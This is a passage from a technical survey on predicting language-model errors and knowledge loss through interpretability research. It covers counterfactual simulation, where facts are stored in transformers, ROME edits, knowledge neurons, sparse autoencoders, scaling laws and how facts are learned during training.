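Both of their predictors are based on the assumption that a model which reliably gets a task right does so systematically. If it departs from its usual method on a new input, its answer is more likely to be wrong.

Counterfactual simulation tests for such departures. It requires a set of ordinary prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. For example, in the price task, which the researchers call PriceTag, they used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights. They found the check on the lower bound in layers 8 to 10 and the check on the upper bound in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price.

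Take a verified prompt that asks whether an item costs between \$5 and \$10, where the item costs \$3. The model correctly says no, because the item fails the lower check. The new prompt has lira signs, bounds of 8 and 12, and an item at 9.50, and the model says yes. If it reached that answer in the usual way, both checks succeeded. The researcher copies the contents of the lower-check subspace from the new run into the verified run. The \$3 item should now count as above its lower bound, so the answer should change to yes. For the upper check, the researcher uses a verified prompt with a \$14 item, and again "no" should become "yes". The score is the share of $k$ verified prompts in which the swap has the expected effect:

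$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer after swap } i = \text{answer the diagram predicts}\right].$$

Averaging over many verified prompts makes the score depend less on accidents of any one of them.

Suppose the item costs 6.20 lira and the model again wrongly answers "yes". That answer implies that the lower check succeeded. If the subspace contains a "no", or something unclear, the verified answer stays at "no" after the swap. The low score then correctly indicates that the answer is unreliable. But the network might instead have mistakenly stored a definite "yes" for the lower check, in which case the swap would work as expected and the method would miss the error. When the expected result comes from the model's own answer, counterfactual simulation can detect answers produced outside the usual mechanism, but not a wrong value that passed through it normally.

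Value probing takes less computation because it needs no swaps when it scores a new prompt. Once the researchers have found a variable's subspace, they train a small classifier to read the variable's value there. The score is the probability that the classifier gives to the most likely value. If it gives "true" a probability of 98% for the lower check, the value is clear. If it gives 55%, the representation lies close to the boundary between true and false, and the answer deserves less trust.

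### Scores on five tasks

The experiments covered five tasks, the first of which was PriceTag. In the second, the model reads a sentence in which one of two names occurs twice and has to output the other name. In the third, it has to name the country a city is in, and in the fourth, it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects. In the fifth, the model is instructed to pretend it knows nothing about Harry Potter, and a user then asks which book a passage comes from. Naming the book counts as an error.

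For each task, Huang and colleagues made two altered versions of the prompts that left the task unchanged but noticeably lowered accuracy. They compared their methods with two kinds of baseline. One was the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to its own output tokens. The other was a probe trained on labelled right and wrong answers to predict correctness from a representation, usually that of the last prompt token. All training used only ordinary prompts. The table shows AUC-ROC for one altered version of each task, with the score on ordinary prompts before the arrow. For confidence, it gives the best of four variants each time, which favours the baseline.

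| Task | Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two bounds | Lira signs | 96% → 91% | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Name that is not repeated | Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Country of a city | Japanese template | 90% → 86% | 0.836 → 0.908 | 0.895 → 0.808 | 0.924 → 0.939 |
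| MMLU | Extra, misleading option | 65% → 55% | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | Reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

The probe often matches or beats counterfactual simulation on ordinary prompts, but it is much less useful on altered ones. It scored 0.444, worse than guessing, on a version of the name task with a reworded template. A developer who chose a warning method by its score on ordinary prompts would have picked the probe for both PriceTag and Harry Potter, and it would have worked poorly in both cases.

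Across the altered prompts, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods and was the best method in eight of the ten tests. It beat the better baseline by more than 0.22 on prices and names, but by only 0.03 to 0.04 on the other three tasks. On ordinary MMLU questions it did slightly worse than confidence. Value probing was usually weaker, scoring 0.777 on the lira prompts but only 0.691 on the Japanese template, where it was well below confidence.

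The PriceTag result also depended on reading the model's answer properly. The figures in the table come from a version that extracts the "yes" or "no" from the output. A version that used the probabilities of the first output tokens scored 0.624 on the lira prompts, slightly below the best confidence score. So the researchers needed to know both the mechanism and the form an answer would take.

On another set of altered prompts for the city task, counterfactual simulation still predicted errors well when the model's accuracy fell. Each prompt gave two example cities from the same country, then asked about a city in another country. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and confidence predicted errors about as well (0.933) as counterfactual simulation did (0.932). When they came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence fell to 0.739, while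 the score for counterfactual simulation was 0.931.

Most of these results come from a single small model. On the city task with ordinary prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.649 for confidence. On a 70-billion-parameter model, confidence scored 0.898, but the researchers did not run counterfactual simulation because it needed too much computation.

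### What the method needs

The forecaster has to know an algorithm for the task, which weakens the most impressive results. Anyone who can write down the diagram for PriceTag or the repeated names can also compute the right answer from the prompt and compare it with the model's. The forecaster can't do this on MMLU, because the diagram covers only how the model selects an option, not how it works out the law or the algebra. A warning would be more useful there, but the gain was small. The results on prices and names are therefore better seen as a demonstration that mechanisms carry information about errors than as a practical tool for those tasks.

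Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on prior knowledge. They reply that other researchers are automating the search for diagrams, and that a program's description of an internal feature could serve as a simple diagram to test by swapping. They also argue that partial knowledge is enough because many tasks share a structure, such as the multiple-choice format, though their MMLU scores support this only modestly. They suggest practical uses, such as helping benchmark builders decide which answers to check by hand.

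Another limitation is that Distributed Alignment Search assumes a variable lies along straight directions, and language models do not encode everything that way. The researchers respond that counterfactual simulation works with any method of locating a variable, and that straight directions can still capture part of a variable that is encoded differently. Even a well-located variable may predict errors poorly. AUC-ROC generally rose with interchange intervention accuracy, but the relationship disappeared as accuracy approached 1. Some early-layer representations had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right.

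The need for labelled examples is a less serious problem, because counterfactual simulation requires only correct answers. An ordinary correctness probe also needs wrong ones, which are scarce when a model is good. But half the answers in each test set were wrong, which makes warnings look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. When half the answers are wrong, four in five flagged answers are wrong. If only 4% are wrong, 1,000 answers produce 32 correct warnings and 192 false ones, so one in seven flagged answers is wrong.

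Timing is a bigger problem for forecasting before release. Counterfactual simulation scores one answer to one prompt after the model has processed that prompt, and then repeats part of the computation for each of the $k$ swaps. This makes it a monitor for a model in use. To turn it into a forecast, a developer would have to collect prompts like those that users will send, run the model on them, and convert the scores into an expected error rate. Huang and colleagues did not test that conversion, and AUC-ROC does not measure how well it works.

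They also did not test what happens after further training, since they located each variable in a model whose weights stayed fixed. Fine-tuning could move the variable, weaken it or replace the whole mechanism. A developer could repeat the search on each new checkpoint, but forecasting degradation from further training would require knowing in advance how mechanisms change as the weights change.

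Cirillo and colleagues list poor performance under distribution shift as a limitation of mechanistic methods in general. This is compatible with the results above, even though the two seem to contradict each other. A mechanism found on ordinary prompts may well stop operating on unusual ones, and then it no longer describes what the network does. Counterfactual simulation uses this breakdown as its warning, but it doesn't show what the network does instead.

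It is also unclear whether a predictor has to be causal. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) used observation alone to predict how small transformers would behave on unfamiliar inputs. In two of Huang's tasks, MMLU and Harry Potter, the causal variable is at the last prompt token, so a probe there counts as both causal and non-causal. Comparing locations is therefore informative mainly for the other tasks.

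### A contest on olympiad problems

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, now under way, that comes closer to forecasting. It builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), in which AI systems solve difficult mathematics problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change, such as new variable names, typing errors or irrelevant extra information. They must predict whether the model will still solve the problem when it is altered in that way. A case counts as fragile if the model fails on most of the altered versions, and the organisers leave out borderline cases. The main measure is the share of cases an entry classifies correctly.

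Mathematicians write each solution as a short program so that the organisers can generate as many altered versions of the problem as they like. For example, one problem gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for the length of a certain segment, and the program computes the answer for any suitable side lengths. Rewording this problem cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 100% to 60%. On another problem, adding typing errors cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 60% to 30%. The organisers present these results as examples of what their changes can do, and the examples don't show how often such drops occur.

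The plan is for the hidden test to use 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, giving about 240 cases. This is a harder setting than Huang's, since nobody has a diagram of how a language model solves an olympiad problem. It also avoids one weakness of counterfactual simulation, because entrants must predict what the model will do on variants they have not seen.

The only published scores are for the organisers' own baselines, neither of which identifies a mechanism. The organisers tested them on a sample of cases with one 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the representation of the last input token reached 58.37%, with a reported spread of 7.5 points, so it may be little better than chance. A classifier that used the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69.23%, with a spread of about 10 points.

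A strong winning entry would not necessarily support the case for mechanisms either. Entrants may use weights and activations, but also token probabilities and other statistics that require no understanding of the network's internals. The published rules also don't appear to stop a team from writing its own variants of a problem and running the model on them. Štefánik and colleagues assume that a model's behaviour on the original problem usually won't be enough to distinguish robust solutions from fragile ones, and say that evidence against this would be valuable too. They plan to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026.

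## Where a network stores what it knows

To forecast what further training will destroy, a developer would need to know which weights a network uses for what. Counterfactual simulation does not provide this information, because it starts from an existing diagram and examines weights that stay fixed. Researchers have studied storage most closely for simple facts, such as which city a landmark is in. Each of these facts has one right answer, so a researcher can change it inside the network and check what else changes.

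### One fact on its way through a transformer

A language model will usually complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion weights, 28 layers) complete sentences like this. For each model, they took about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly and blocked parts of the computation to see which ones the answer depended on.

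Recall begins at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Needle". Early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the activations at that position. Researchers examined these activations by converting them into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, as the network does after its last layer. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the higher layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at this position cut that share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for switching off attention there.

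The words "is in the city of" specify the relation, which is the kind of fact about the Space Needle needed to complete the sentence. Attention carries this information to the last position. In later layers, attention heads at that position use the enriched representation of the subject to extract the answer. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the words outside the subject, the probability of the right answer fell by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered that probability by up to 60%, with the largest effect in later layers.

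For 68.2% of the sentences, the right answer ranked first in the attention output of at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's activations, so attention was selecting it from many candidates, not copying the top one.

Networks also recall facts by other routes. In about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that draw on the subject and the relation together, and reports that some information about the subject moves first to the words of the relation and from there to the last position. The evidence therefore supports one main route for recall among several. It comes only from correct answers, so it is of limited use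 for predicting how recall goes wrong.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

Much of the work on stored facts starts from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. Each layer has two weight matrices, and apart from a constant term it computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i .$$

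The layer compares each row $k_i$ of the first matrix, called a key, with the input $x$ to get a score. The function $f$ sets negative scores to zero. Each row $v_i$ of the second matrix is a value, and the layer multiplies each value by its key's score and adds up the results. If three keys have scores of 0.2, 0 and 1.5, the output is $0.2v_1 + 1.5v_3$.

Geva and colleagues examined 160 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They retrieved the 25 pieces of text that matched each key most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. The patterns were mostly surface features in the lower layers, such as text ending in "substitutes", and more often topics in the higher layers, such as television shows.

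The values were harder to interpret. In the higher layers, a value's top token matched the next word of its key's best example only about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single memory. So the study that introduced these memories already suggested that they work in combination.

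Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, claimed more narrowly that a handful of neurons express each fact. They gave BERT, a model that fills in blanks, sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They raised a neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal level and added up how strongly the probability of "Dublin" responded at each step. They kept only the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact, which left about four per fact.

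Setting these "knowledge neurons" to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Facts with different relations shared almost no neurons. The neurons therefore influence recall, but recall must also depend on something else, because the correct answer kept most of its probability when they were set to zero.

### Causal tracing and the rank-one edit

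Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, approached the question by damaging a fact and then repairing it. Their method, causal tracing, needs three runs of the network:

1. In the clean run, the model completes the sentence about the Space Needle, and the researcher saves all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial representation of "The Space Needle", so the model usually no longer answers "Seattle".
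3. In the restored run, the subject stays noisy, but the researcher puts back the saved activations at one token and layer.

The effect of the restored activations is

$$P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noisy subject, one state restored}) - P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noisy subject}).$$

In GPT-2 XL, the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network look up facts about the subject.

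They tested this by writing new facts into one of these layers. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats the layer's second matrix, $W$, as a table that turns keys into values. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first finds the key $k_*$, which is the pattern inside the layer when the model reads "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris". Finally, it replaces $W$ with

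$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the output the editor wants and the current one. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how strongly each direction in the space of keys is represented in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the layer produces the new value for the Space Needle. The edit is "rank-one" because it adds the product of a column and a row.

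The same formula shows what happens to other subjects. The output for another key $k$ shifts by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\times\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Suppose that keys have only two numbers and that $k_*$ is (0.6, 0.8). If ordinary text uses both directions equally, a subject with the key (1, 0) receives 60% of the correction meant for the Space Needle, and a subject with the key (0, 1) receives 80%. If the first number is typically twice as large as the second in ordinary text, $C^{-1}$ reduces the first share to about 21% but raises the second to 110%. The edit therefore leaks less into the directions that ordinary text uses most and more into those it uses less.

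In tests on false statements, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer after nearly every edit, and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After edits based on knowledge neurons, the model preferred the new answer in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before editing.

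### Editing a fact in the wrong place

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on individual facts instead of comparing averages, tracing 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Editing methods had succeeded in layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts outside that range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

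They then edited each fact at several layers and measured how far each edit moved the model towards the new answer. With ROME, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in this measure, and adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised the figure to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful when tracing effects were stronger.

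ROME's effectiveness may partly explain this result. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, a task that has little practical use and closely resembles tracing.

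These results refute the assumption that the best place to edit a fact is where tracing finds it, and they undermine the reverse argument that a successful edit shows where the fact was stored. They do not refute tracing as a measurement of which activations carry a fact while the model answers. The evidence about the last token of the subject also still holds, since ROME works better there on average than at other tokens.

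A possible explanation is that each layer adds to a running total, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. If so, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. But the researchers note that swapping a transformer's layers around usually damages it badly, which counts against this explanation.

The distinction matters for forecasting because further training, like editing, changes weights. If a researcher can't use tracing to find which layer to change to overwrite one chosen fact, a developer probably can't use it to predict which facts a round of fine-tuning will overwrite. This is an inference, since Hase and colleagues edited one fact at a time and did not train on broad datasets.

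### What knowledge neurons do

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) also questioned whether knowledge neurons contain knowledge. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, they applied the same search to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT that responded to the singular words "this" and "that", and another that responded to "these" and "those". Grammatical number therefore seemed to be as localised as a fact such as the capital of Ireland. Suppressing the neurons shifted word probabilities but rarely changed which word the model predicted.

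Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of which words go together, and that calling these patterns knowledge is "at best, an oversimplification". They support this with two tests that the editing method ROME failed. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also answer "Rome" when asked for Canada's capital. An edit about how dentists treat toothache should also change the model's answers about "tooth pain".

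*Darkness Visible* (2026) argues that these neurons direct information instead of storing it. It repeats the search on 20 prompts in one layer of a language model. Eight neurons each turned up in at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although prompts about Paris and Jupiter should have picked out different neurons if neurons stored particular facts. Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. The test was small and removed 20 neurons per prompt, whereas Dai and colleagues removed about four per fact, so it doesn't directly overturn their result in BERT.

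A model's recall of facts about a subject can still depend heavily on a single neuron. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes early-layer neurons that are each linked to one person, place or other entity. Suppressing such a neuron stops the model from recalling facts about that entity, while activating it is often enough to make the model recall them. The same neuron responds to the entity's abbreviations, misspellings and names in other languages. The effect holds for a substantial subset of entities and is clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, but is weaker and less consistent in the other models tested.

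An access neuron would be useful to a forecaster because damage to it would probably affect many facts about one entity. But the forecaster couldn't tell from the neuron what those facts are. And since the effect varies between models, a developer would have to search each new model for such neurons before relying on them.

### Edits in realistic use

Tests of edited models often make them look better than they are. A common procedure, called teacher forcing, gives the model the correct beginning of the answer and tests only whether it predicts the next token. In real use, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Suppose it gets each token of a five-token answer right 80% of the time when the earlier ones are correct. Teacher forcing gives a score of 80%, but the model writes the whole answer correctly only about 33% of the time. *The Mirage of Model Editing*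 (2025) compared the two procedures and found that every editing method scored lower when the model wrote its own answers, and that the weaker methods lost the most.

An edit may also change a fact without changing the answers that depend on it. A model edited to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft should also change its answer about which college Microsoft's founder attended. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms*, cite an editing method after which Vicuna-7B, a 7-billion-weight model, got 99.7% of the edited facts right but only 6.9% of the questions that required a further step. They suggest that the model may have memorised the answers to the longer questions separately, in which case changing the basic fact would not affect them.

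The measured damage to other facts depends on which facts are tested. Meng and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning on single facts in GPT-2 XL as a comparison for ROME. On one benchmark, accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On another, which asked about similar subjects, the model preferred the right answer in 40.4% of cases, down from 78.1%. Two other editing methods, KE and MEND, also affected similar subjects. After either method changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist. A developer who checks a random sample of facts after a small update could therefore miss most of the harm.

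Repeated edits can break the whole model. Each ROME edit adds another term to the matrix without removing the earlier ones. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that the norm of the edited matrix, a measure of the overall size of its entries, always rose with the number of updates, while activations after the edited layers shrank. The norm grew under several editing methods and under fine-tuning restricted to part of the network. The paper links this growth to the model's general failure after many edits.

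How fast the norms of edited matrices grow depends on the editing method. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that in Llama3-8B, the norms grew to more than 10 times their original size with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads edits over several layers, but only doubled with AlphaEdit, a newer method. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports more extreme growth in GPT-J, where 10,000 edits raised one matrix's norm from about 106 to nearly 21,000. The paper's own method, REVIVE, protects the matrix's most important directions and greatly reduces the growth. The paper also tests REVIVE on Llama 3 with up to 20,000 edits.

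A developer can track a matrix's norm without knowing any of the facts the matrix helps produce. Rapid growth in the norm is a reason to stop editing, but it doesn't show which facts the model will lose.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are hard to interpret partly because networks seem to represent more things than they have neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) points out that a language model often stores more facts than it has neurons, so a single neuron must help store several. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks do this by representing features, such as a topic or a property of a word, as overlapping directions in activation space.

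Two neurons, for example, can represent three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$a=(1,\,0),\qquad b=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad c=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If only $a$ is present, the activations are (1, 0). Multiplying them by each direction gives readings of 1 for $a$ and −0.5 for the other two. A later layer that sets negative readings to zero would recover $a$ exactly. If $a$ and $b$ are both present, each gives a reading of 0.5, half the correct value. If all three are present, they cancel out and the activations are zero. So the arrangement works well only when few features are present at once. With thousands of neurons, a network can fit a very large number of directions that barely overlap.

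Superposition makes damage hard to confine to one feature. In the example, weakening the first neuron affects all three features. A developer who knows that training has changed a neuron may still not know which features have degraded.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate the features again. An autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce its input, in this case the activations $x$ from one layer of a language model. Its hidden layer $h$ has more units than $x$ has numbers, but training pushes most of them to zero for any one input. A common training objective is to minimise

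$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |h_j|,$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many units. Researchers then look at which texts activate each hidden unit and give it a label, such as "legal language". The result is a dictionary of candidate features.

This objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active units, and different dictionaries may do about equally well. One might have a single feature for capital cities, while another has separate features for European capitals and all others. The tool meant to explain the network can therefore be underspecified too, and the random numbers that training starts from can influence which dictionary results.

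An autoencoder also learns only from the activations its training text produces, so it may miss a feature that rarely appears in the text and merge two that always occur together. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found using chat transcripts, but that did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. A dictionary made before release could fail in the same way if users' inputs differ from the text used to build it.

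Results on practical tasks are mixed. Lee and colleagues report that the developers of Sieve, a set of autoencoders trained on computer code, improved a model's performance on problems requiring regular expressions (patterns for searching text) by strengthening related features. But they consider steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a feature's direction, currently too inconsistent for reliable debugging. A tool that can improve performance on a chosen coding problem may still be unreliable for predicting failures on unforeseen inputs.

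Autoencoders may also offer less of an advantage over the network's own parts than their popularity suggests. *The Knowledge Microscope* argues that autoencoder features are better than neurons for studying facts. But *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the keys and values already in feed-forward layers are nearly as easy to interpret. In any case, labeling a feature is a weaker achievement than predicting what happens when training changes it.

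### What an inventory would have to contain

Researchers can now find much of the route by which a given model recalls a given fact. For some entities, they can also find a neuron that the model depends on to access what it knows about them. Nobody can yet produce a full inventory of what a model knows, and it isn't entirely clear what should count as an entry. Ye and colleagues note that researchers usually credit a model with knowing a fact if it correctly answers a question about it. But a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer the reverse question, and Meng and colleagues needed separate edits for the two directions. An inventory might therefore need several entries for what a person would call one fact.

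Another obstacle is how much a model knows. Dai and colleagues used 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, a large set by the standards of this research. But no one has listed most of what a model trained on trillions of tokens can recall, and the research on facts barely covers other abilities, such as following an argument or judging when to refuse a request.

A list of subjects would be useful even without a complete understanding of storage. For a planned ROME edit, the formula above gives the shift in the edited layer's output for any key, so a developer could calculate the shift for each listed subject in advance and examine those with large shifts more closely. This would not cover subjects missing from the list. The effects of ordinary training are even harder to predict, because training changes many layers over many steps and the parts can change roles. In OLMo-7B, for example, *Time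 Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found that general-purpose parts of the recall process formed first and specialised ones later.

A developer can estimate how much a model has forgotten without a full inventory of what it knows. Suppose they randomly choose 10,000 questions that the model answers correctly, then ask them again after fine-tuning. If the model now gets 300 wrong, it has lost about 3%. But this test measures damage only after training, and it estimates an average. Unless the questions include enough rare facts, the test reveals little about the loss of those facts, which are most at risk when models train on model outputs. To predict which facts a model will lose, a forecaster needs a list that includes those facts and a rule for how the planned training will affect each one.

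## How knowledge forms during training and whether its course can be extrapolated

Developers might find a rule for how training changes stored facts by comparing checkpoints saved throughout a run. If knowledge forms in a regular way, they might be able to use the first part of a run to predict the rest, including what the model will lose.

### The finished model as a snapshot

Biderman and colleagues make the general case for this approach. They object to correcting a model's behaviour only after training, which they call "fix it in post". When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model. Biderman and colleagues would rather ask why a model developed a behaviour, because the answer would apply to every model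 that the same training process produces.

Of the three goals (predicting the outcome of training, intervening in a run that is going wrong, and designing training to produce chosen properties), the last is not yet possible, even for simple properties. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in a profession in proportion to their share of the profession's workforce. Training on pictures with that same share of women is not enough, and no current training method achieves this.

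Prediction has one clear success, which is forecasting loss. Loss is a model's average error at predicting the next token, and perplexity is the exponential of it. Researchers train several small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend the curve to a larger model or a longer run. For a fixed model size and data mix, a common form of this scaling law is

$$L(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

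where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ is the loss that more data cannot remove. In a made-up example with $E = 2$ and $\beta = 0.3$, a loss of 3.00 at 1 billion tokens would fall to 2.50 at 10 billion and 2.25 at 100 billion, because each tenfold increase in data halves the excess over 2. The forecast for a trillion tokens is then about 2.13. Laboratories use forecasts of this sort to plan runs and to notice early when one has gone off course. Researchers have also extended them to some benchmarks.

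Research on memorisation gives some support for using checkpoints. In earlier work led by Biderman, researchers tried to forecast which passages a large model would be able to recite word for word. Partly trained checkpoints of the large model predicted this better than fully trained smaller models. That is plausible, since a checkpoint already reflects that particular training run. But the researchers judged their method insufficient, and Biderman and colleagues still list the question as open.

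They do not regard a fitted curve as understanding, because it doesn't explain why training produces the result. A forecaster can still use any curve that works, but without an explanation, it is hard to know when the curve will stop working. A change in the data could make it fail, since Kang's group had to fit a separate curve for each mix of real and synthetic text.

### Facts arrive after a plateau

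It is hard to tell when a model learns a fact from ordinary text, because the fact may appear in many forms and the model may infer it from other facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, avoided this problem by inventing a population of people, each with a unique name and six attributes, including birthplace, university and employer. A program wrote each biography by picking a sentence template for each attribute, filling it in, and shuffling the sentences. Each test biography used templates that the model had not seen for that person, so the model could not succeed by reciting a memorised sentence.

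They trained a transformer with 8 layers and about 44 million weights on these biographies, and measured its loss only on the tokens that stated an attribute. They compared this with the lowest loss possible from knowing how common each answer is, but nothing about individuals. With 16 equally common universities, for example, this baseline would be $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. A model with a lower loss must have learned something about particular people.

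The loss fell quickly to the baseline as the model learned which answers were common. It stayed there, sometimes for a long time, then fell again as the model began to connect people with their attributes. The same pattern appeared with different learning rates, model sizes and numbers of people, and even when a recurrent network replaced attention.

The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. This makes sense if the model must train on several biographies of someone before it can link the attributes to that person. If each training step covers 100 biographies, a given person comes up about once every 100 steps in a population of 10,000 and once every 400 steps in a population of 40,000. So a forecaster who knows the data can estimate when learning will begin, although the flat loss curve alone doesn't show when that will be.

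The model was changing during the plateau even though its loss was not. To show this, Zucchet and colleagues saved checkpoints from one model, then trained a second from scratch with its attention patterns replaced by those from a checkpoint. The second model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the first model's plateau. It learned more slowly with patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps than with untrained ones. Early in training, the model attends mainly to the words that indicate the type of attribute and little to the name. Attention to the name rises during the plateau, which lets corrections from training reach the part of the text that identifies the person.

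That rise in attention might be an early sign that the plateau is about to end, but the researchers used it to explain the plateau, not to forecast its length.

They found that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, presumably because recall circuits could form on the common cases and then be reused. They made the frequency of the $k$-th most common person proportional to $1/k^{\alpha}$. The plateau was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8; at 0.7, the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth. But the uneven mix then slowed learning about rare people. Training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards avoided this trade-off, and the final model could recall more.

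### New facts damage old ones

The model began to hallucinate when it began to learn facts, so in this setting a developer should expect hallucination as soon as a model starts recalling individual facts. When asked about a person who wasn't in its training data, the model gave wrong attributes with too much confidence. Suppose there are again 16 equally common universities, and the model gives one of them 85% and the other fifteen 1% each. For a stranger, the favoured university is right only one time in 16, so the average loss is about 6.2 bits, compared with 4 for a model that gives all 16 equal probability. The model was still less confident about strangers than about people from its training data, so researchers can detect this hallucination across a population.

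Overconfidence also made the model harder to update. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned it on biographies of new people, and within a few hundred steps it forgot much of what it knew about the original ones, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made it forget more. With longer training, it did learn the new facts. Mixing in biographies of the original people, a technique called replay, reduced the lasting damage, but the model's knowledge of them still dropped at first. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people caused no comparable damage.

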